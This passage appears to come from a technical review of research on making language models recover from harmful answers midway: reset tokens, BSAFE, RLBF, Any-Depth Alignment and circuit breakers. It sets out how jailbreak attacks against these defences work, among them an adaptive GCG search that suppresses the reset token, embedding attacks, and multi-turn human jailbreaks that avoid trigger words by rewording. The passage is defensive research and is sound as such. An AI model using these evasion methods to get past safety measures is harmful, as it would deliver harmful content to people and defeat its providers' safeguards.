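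Backtracking helps more when the model samples tokens at random than when it always picks the most likely one. With one random sample per prompt, the comparison Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time and the backtracking model 2.8%. A user can ask repeatedly and keep the worst answer. With ten samples per prompt, the comparison model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts and the backtracking model to 16%. For Gemma, backtracking reduced that share from over 80% to 39%.

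### An attack on the reset token

Zhang and colleagues also ran three existing attacks and designed an adaptive one. The adaptive attack extends GCG. Given a harmful opening *t*, it looks for the suffix *a* that minimises:

−log P(t | x, a) + Σᵢ max(0, 5 + log P(reset | x, a, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

The first term makes the harmful opening more likely. The second penalises every position where the probability of a reset exceeds e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If the model still writes the opening, continues for a while and then resets, the program adds the extra text to *t* and searches again. The search can run for up to an hour per prompt on one high-end GPU, roughly four times GCG's usual budget.

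| Attack | Llama ASR, no resets | Llama ASR, backtracking | Llama reset rate | Gemma ASR, no resets | Gemma ASR, backtracking | Gemma reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |

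Compared with GCG, the adaptive attack roughly halved Llama's reset rate but raised the attack success rate by only 4.5 points. At least 42% of the answers were safe without any reset, so the search apparently had trouble suppressing the reset token and eliciting harmful answers at the same time.

AutoDAN did better without targeting the reset token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its long, role-playing prompts were too unlike the training data. Llama reset in 84.5% of AutoDAN attacks, yet 37.0% of all AutoDAN attacks on it succeeded. These figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least a fifth of the attacks the model withdrew its answer and then wrote a harmful one anyway. Zhang and colleagues say that answers after a reset are almost always safe, but that evidently doesn't hold under this attack. They mention that the provider could send a fixed refusal whenever the model resets.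 That would have kept AutoDAN's success on Llama below 16%, but it would also have turned every needless reset into a refusal.

All these tests assume that the provider controls the reset token. The attacker may know the model's weights but cannot put the token into a prompt or change its probability. This assumption is realistic for users of a company's service, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can block the token or read the text that the provider's software would have deleted. Refusals learned through recovery augmentation don't depend on a special token, although further training can weaken them too.

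### Deleting only the harmful part

A reset is suitable when the whole answer should be discarded. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a model that writes pages of good code and then one unrequested offensive comment, where a reset would also delete the code. In their method, the model marks the problem with a special token, copies out the offending passage, writes a replacement and continues. Each safety policy has its own token, so a provider can, for example, relax the rules on medical advice for a medical researcher without changing those on hate speech.

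The researchers tested this by having Gemma-2-9B continue 100 answers that start out helpful and turn toxic partway through. The standard model produced harmful continuations 52% of the time, a model trained to reset 45%, and BSAFE 9%. The gap is hard to interpret, partly because the test answers closely resemble BSAFE's training data. The paper also credits the resetting method in this experiment to Qi and colleagues, who used no reset token, so the 45% may be the result for recovery augmentation instead.

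BSAFE also offers a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Sel and colleagues limit how much fine-tuning changes the model wherever the original model would probably have backtracked, whereas Qi and colleagues' constraint protects only the first few tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, prefilling attacks with HEx-PHI requests succeeded 80.3% of the time with Qi and colleagues' constraint and 7.7% with Sel and colleagues'.

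Copying out the harmful passage wastes tokens, and training on the BSAFE data made the model's ordinary answers worse. In a later comparison, a judge preferred the standard model's answers 71.8% of the time. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF). Their model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. They also made new training data, called BSAFE+, by inserting harmful passages into good answers that the model wrote itself. Training on this data brought the judge's preference back to almost even.

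They then train the model by reinforcement learning on its own answers, with a second language model as critic:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| leaves harm in the answer without deleting anything | −1 |

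Unlike Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs, this scheme penalises every needless deletion. It still favours caution, because if the model's corrections always succeed, deletion raises the expected reward once the chance of harm exceeds 43%.

The tests include circuit breakers, a method from Zou and colleagues that disrupts the internal states behind harmful text. LMSYS is a collection of real chatbot conversations. Middle filling places harmful text after a harmless beginning. The ranges cover five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

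| ASR | Standard model | Circuit breakers | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LMSYS requests | 24–28% | 17–21% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Middle filling | 68–81% | 13–18% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |

The GCG rows need some caution because the paper doesn't name the model tested. The standard model's rates match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If Sel and colleagues did test that model, RLBF's 4.7% on AdvBench can be compared with 19.0% for recovery augmentation. If they took the baseline from the earlier paper and tested the defences on newer models, the rows mix different models. Sel and colleagues also reran Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack and found RLBF's rates unchanged. This could be because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and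 we can't tell which without reset rates.

Blocking the deletion tokens raised the ASR on LMSYS requests from 1% to 18%, not far below the standard model's 24%. Most of the protection therefore comes from deleting harmful text rather than from not generating it. The 18% also roughly indicates how much safety remains when someone running the weights switches the mechanism off.

### Making the model start its turn again

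All these methods need retraining. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining the model by using its readiness to refuse at the start of an answer. Chat software places a short marker before each answer to show where the model's turn begins. At regular intervals, the method makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, inserts this marker again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. A second version skips the extra text and applies a simple classifier, or probe, to the model's internal state at the marker.

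To test this, the researchers first measured how refusal falls with depth. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, used the openings of these answers as prefixes, and searched each tested model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefix cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens and between about 0% and 15% at greater depths, up to 2,500 tokens. Reinserting the marker restored its refusal rate to at least 90% at every depth. A keyword search misses answers that turn harmless without a stock refusal, so the low figures may somewhat overstate the harm. Still, models released in 2025 had much the same weakness as Llama-2.

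The tests also include recovery augmentation, under the name "deep alignment", but neither circuit breakers nor the reset token. The rates below are for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens:

| Refusal rate | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery augmentation | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Marker reinserted | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
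| Marker with probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues take this as proof that recovery training only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer. But Qi and colleagues trained on prefixes of at most 100 tokens, so refusing about half the time at five times that depth is considerable generalisation. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also measured over-refusal, which Qi and colleagues had not. On XSTest, the Gemma model with recovery augmentation refused 12.8% of harmless requests, compared with 14.0% for the standard model, though over-refusal was higher with Llama-2.

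Recovery augmentation reduced the average success rate of four attacks through the prompt on AdvBench from 47.0% to 12.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores many rewrites at once. On Gemma, recovery augmentation worked against GCG but hardly at all against AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time. Reinserting the marker lowered the averages to 4.5% for Llama and 19.5% for Gemma, and the probe lowered them to 1.5% and 2.0%.

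Recovery training was also fragile. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, the Gemma model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their augmented model stayed fairly safe after harmless fine-tuning, but they tested it with direct requests. The ability to recover may fade well before the ability to refuse at the start.

Reinserting the marker can only bring out refusals that a model has already learned. Ministral-8B complied with almost every attack without the method, and its average attack success rate was still 60.0% with it. Like the reset token, the method depends on the provider keeping it switched on.

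Models that reason at length before answering can go wrong in the reasoning itself. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that checks each reasoning step and inserts a short phrase when a step looks unsafe. Phrases such as "Wait, think again" did little unless they mentioned safety. *Self-ReSET* (2026) instead trains the model to recover. It collects unsafe beginnings from the model's own reasoning, restarts the model from them, and rewards it for getting back to a safe answer. Because these beginnings change as the model does, training stays focused on the model's current mistakes.

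## Circuit breakers: disrupting the internal states behind harmful text

Recovery augmentation, DeRTa and the reset token all train a model on the words it should write once a harmful answer has begun. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues instead change the internal calculations that produce the harmful text. Most of them worked at Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security, or at the Center for AI Safety.

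A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, using the vectors of earlier tokens as well, and the last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's internal representations, or internal states. Texts with similar meanings tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

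### The argument

Many different attacks can lead to the same output. A user might get the threatening letter through a prefilled opening, an optimised suffix, a role-play or a translation. Adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks, may stop those attacks but miss new ones.

The second premise is that, whichever attack was used, the model can only write the threatening letter if its internal states represent a threat. If both premises hold, disrupting those states should also stop attacks that never appeared in training. Zou and colleagues add that writing an answer takes many steps, and the defence only has to succeed at one of them to stop the attack.

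The method depends mostly on the second premise, which is an empirical claim. A threatening letter written in code, or one that calls the threat something else, might pass through quite different states. The states may also differ between kinds of harm, which Zou and colleagues tested by training a separate model on each of six categories of harm and trying each model on all six. Protection was strongest in the category used for training, and training on broad categories carried over to the others better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The method therefore needs examples of most kinds of harm, though it may not need examples of every attack.

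### Representation rerouting

The training method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of texts. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains texts on which training should not change the model: ordinary conversations, harmless questions from XSTest and, for Llama-3, refusals of harmful requests.

A frozen copy of the original model reads the same texts as the model in training. If *s* is the original model's internal state at some token and *s′* is the new model's, the two losses are:

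L(break) = max(0, cos(s, s′))

L(retain) = ‖s − s′‖

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. On harmful texts, training turns the new state away from the old one until they are at right angles, where the cut-off at zero stops it. Without the cut-off, the loss would keep falling until the new state pointed the opposite way. On the retain set, the second loss penalises any movement away from the old state.

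The weights of the two losses change during training. At step *t* of *T*, they are:

c(break) = α · (1 − t/2T)

c(retain) = α · t/2T

With the α of 10 that Zou and colleagues used for Llama-3, the weight on the breaking loss falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on the loss that preserves ordinary behaviour rises from 0 to 5. The model can therefore change freely at first but is pushed more and more to restore its ordinary behaviour. The training applies the breaking loss at layers 10 and 20 and runs for 150 steps, which takes about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU.

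Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes its harmful states hard to reach. When it processes a request for a threatening letter followed by the letter, its states may partly reflect the refusal it would have given. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests, to remove the cue to refuse. Across six attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

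### Broken text instead of a refusal

The loss steers the model away from its old states without specifying what it should write instead. If an attacker prefills "Dear neighbour, if you are still here on Friday,", the continuation might be "the of of door the and the". According to Zou and colleagues, the model commonly starts on harmful content and then lapses into meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous. They left it to future work to reroute the states towards a refusal or towards the token that ends an answer.

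"Deep refusal" is therefore a poor label for circuit breakers. They can act deep in an answer, but the text then breaks down instead of turning into a refusal. The user gets no explanation, and the harmful opening stays on the screen, as it does with recovery augmentation. Llama-3 should still refuse a direct request for the letter in the ordinary way, because the retain set preserves that behavior.

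Circuit breakers can disrupt a model's internal states before it writes anything. When Zou and colleagues prefilled the opening of a dangerous set of instructions, the defended Llama-3's states diverged from the original model's while it was still reading the prefilled text. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, they disguised the key word, and the states changed only after the model had started writing. The defence still worked, but its timing depended on the wording, which one would not expect from the second premise.

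### Results on HarmBench

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and standard attacks. They added three attacks that need more access than a chat window gives: prefilling, an embedding attack that replaces part of the input with vectors that correspond to no word, and a representation attack that alters the model's internal states while it runs. The averages cover nine attacks and the requests with no attack applied.

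| ASR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Representation attack | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

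The training data contained none of these attacks, although Zou and colleagues chose the training settings using attack examples from a separate part of HarmBench. As the argument predicts, a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG let through 7.8% of GCG attacks, slightly fewer than the circuit-breaker model, but 46.9% of prefilling attacks and 59.9% of PAIR attacks.

The prefilling test was mild. Zou and colleagues used generic openings, such as "Sure, here's a message threatening someone", and they note that prefilling part of an actual harmful answer can be a more effective attack. Qi and colleagues prefilled real harmful answers, so their results for recovery augmentation can't be compared directly with the 3.3% here.

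Capability hardly changed. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. Over-refusal rose more. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the share that Llama-3 refused or answered with broken text grew from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's share grew from 2.0% to 3.4%. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6% of them.

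The same training works on models that use software tools. An attacker can force such a model to begin its answer with a particular command, which resembles prefilling. Under this attack, Llama-3 carried out 82% of harmful requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them.

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling internal states. The embedding attack succeeded against Cygnet 7.9% of the time, and every other attack had a success rate of 0.0%. Cygnet also scored higher than the original model on the capability tests.

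### Reading the states instead of changing them

If harmful text depends on recognisable internal states, a provider could leave the model unchanged and monitor it for those states. Zou and colleagues tried this with probes that read the internal state at each token of the answer. When a probe detects harm, the software stops the answer and shows a refusal message. The researchers set the probes' sensitivity so that false alarms on WildChat were about as frequent as with rerouting.

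| Average ASR over five settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural-network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Representation rerouting | 3.1% | 11.2% |

Rerouting did better on average, but the neural-network probe came close on Mistral and beat it against both hand-written attacks and the embedding attack. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking the whole answer, whether or not training disrupts the states. Probes also give the user a clear refusal. However, they do not protect against someone running the weights, and neither does the reset token. The attackers in this comparison also did not know about the probes or try to evade them.

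*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that an earlier pattern of refusal activity inside the model often survives even when an attack such as GCG has suppressed the final refusal signal. The paper's detector checks for that pattern, whereas Zou and colleagues' probes check for signs of harm.

### Attacks by people who have the weights

In July 2024, a month after the circuit-breaker paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the embedding attack on the two published models and reported the results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They suspected the original test had been too weak, because attacks with this much freedom nearly always succeed in other areas of machine learning.

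A better search method and starting point raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. The rate then rose to 100% on both models when the search collected 20 responses to each request and the attack counted as successful if any of them was harmful.

This attack needs the model's weights. The attacker has to compute how each number in the input affects the output and then feed in vectors that no text could produce, while users of a chat service can send only text. Zou and colleagues called the attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agree when a company keeps its weights private. But the attack is a real threat to open-weight models, including those without circuit breakers, since it also reached 100% on three such models.

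The result weakens Zou and colleagues' claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. The low success rate of the embedding attack was some of their strongest evidence, but the model evidently still had the ability. Rerouting had disrupted the internal states that the training texts produced, and a more thorough search found attacks that avoided those states. Zou and colleagues had released their code and models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for helping with the evaluation.

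### Human testers and longer conversations

Attacks through ordinary conversation matter more for most deployed models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional testers at Scale AI attack four defences built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: circuit breakers, Cygnet, DeRTa and latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal states during training and teaches it to refuse anyway.

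The testers used a chat window and could not prefill answers. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, a tester had up to 30 minutes, and one or two others could try if the first failed. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both approved it. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
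|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% (Zou and colleagues' tests) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% |

More than nine in ten of the successful human attacks took several turns. This doesn't contradict Zou and colleagues, who limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but real users can keep a conversation going. Cygnet had withstood nearly every automated attack, yet human attackers succeeded against it more often than against plain circuit breakers. Its figure is harder to compare, because Li and colleagues tested Cygnet through the company's interface, where the set-up may have differed.

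DeRTa did far worse than in Yuan and colleagues' own tests. GCG alone succeeded against it 35.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% in their tests of a model trained from raw Llama-3-8B. The starting model, the requests and the grading all differed, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

Li and colleagues did not have their testers try Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a defence, so we can't tell how much any of the four methods helped against human attackers, only that none was enough. The comparison between defences is also rough, because different testers worked on different models.

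The testers' comments help explain the numbers. Several found that the circuit-breaker model broke down at particular terms, and that they could often avoid this by using other words for the same things. This is a weakness in the second premise, because if new vocabulary is enough to avoid the disrupted states, those states partly track wording rather than harm. But once the model had produced broken text, it kept doing so, and the tester had to restart or return to an earlier point. With DeRTa, a tester could persuade the model to resume helping after it had begun to refuse, so a breakdown may protect better than a polite refusal in a long conversation.

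### Circuit breakers against recovery augmentation

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of circuit breakers with Qi and colleagues' method. It also proposes a method called DeepRefusal, which combines harmful prefixes with a change to the internal states.

DeepRefusal relies on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal states. To find it, one subtracts the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the states makes a model comply. If *r* is the direction, scaled to length one, the removal is:

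h′ = h − (r · h) r

During training, DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens but still requires the model to refuse, so the model has to rebuild its refusal without the usual signal. In some examples, the model also has to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

Against prefilling, both older methods held up on all four models tested. Recovery augmentation let through at most 3.0% of attacks and circuit breakers at most 5.4%. The other attacks separated them:

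| Attack and model | No defence | Recovery augmentation | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GCG, Llama-2-7B | 34.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| GCG, Mistral-7B | 82.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| GCG, Gemma-7B | 46.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Code Attack, Llama-3-8B | 87.1% | 46.7% | 45.7% | 0.2% |
| Code Attack, Llama-2-7B | 49.0% | 1.2% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
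| Code Attack, Mistral-7B | 86.5% | 92.5% | 15.4% | 73.5% |
| Code Attack, Gemma-7B | 89.6% | 73.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Circuit breakers usually did better than recovery augmentation, as one would expect if they depend less on the form of an attack. The exceptions were on Llama-2, where recovery augmentation did slightly better against GCG and far better against Code Attack. Plain refusal training on the same data also reduced Code Attack's success rate to 0.4% on that model, so the harmful prefixes probably didn't cause that improvement. Xie and colleagues' version of recovery augmentation also differed from the original in using only short prefixes of nearly constant length.

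On a mix of harmless questions from XSTest and a similar test, circuit breakers had a lower over-refusal rate than recovery augmentation on every model, with ranges of 16.5% to 27.0% and 20.0% to 43.0% respectively. Xie and colleagues counted broken text as a refusal, so the lower rate isn't the result of grading broken text as an answer. It may be partly due to the XSTest questions in Zou and colleagues' retain set. DeepRefusal's rate ranged from 8.5% to 30.5%.

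Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers lower Llama-3's mathematics score from 75.44 to 42.84. But the 42.84 and the general-knowledge score beside it match those they list for Mistral, so they are probably a copying error. On the other three models, circuit breakers changed the mathematics score by less than two points.

When Xie and colleagues trained DeepRefusal on Llama-3 without harmful prefixes, attacks that remove the refusal direction still almost never worked, but prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. When they trained it with the prefixes but without removing the direction, which is their version of recovery augmentation, prefilling succeeded 3.0% of the time and attacks that remove the direction succeeded 77.7% of the time. Making the internal refusal signal robust did not teach the model to recover partway through an answer, and for that it still needed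 the examples that Qi and colleagues had proposed.

### Text inserted partway through an answer

Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, insert a few tokens at an arbitrary point while the model is writing and find that this can substantially change how safely it continues. How closely a model's internal states align with its refusal directions does not predict how well it withstands the insertion, so two models with equally strong internal signs of refusal could respond very differently to the same inserted tokens.

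The finding is about signals of refusal, while circuit breakers act on the states behind harmful text, so it doesn't directly show that rerouting fails. But it is a reason not to judge a defence by its internal states alone. Zou and colleagues' plots of diverging states confirm that their training changed the model as intended, but only attacks can show whether the change is enough to protect it. The attacks on circuit breakers by Zou, Schwinn, Li, Xie and their colleagues all used models of seven or eight billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, much smaller and older than the leading models of 2026.

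Park and Kim respond by training models on answers with simulated insertions, and report that this also helps against attacks on the first few tokens. Lyu and colleagues found similar results with their own insertion training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It stopped prefilling attacks about as well as recovery training did, except with the shortest prefixes, and reduced GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%. Both groups use Qi and colleagues' approach of training on damaged answers, but put the damage anywhere in the text.
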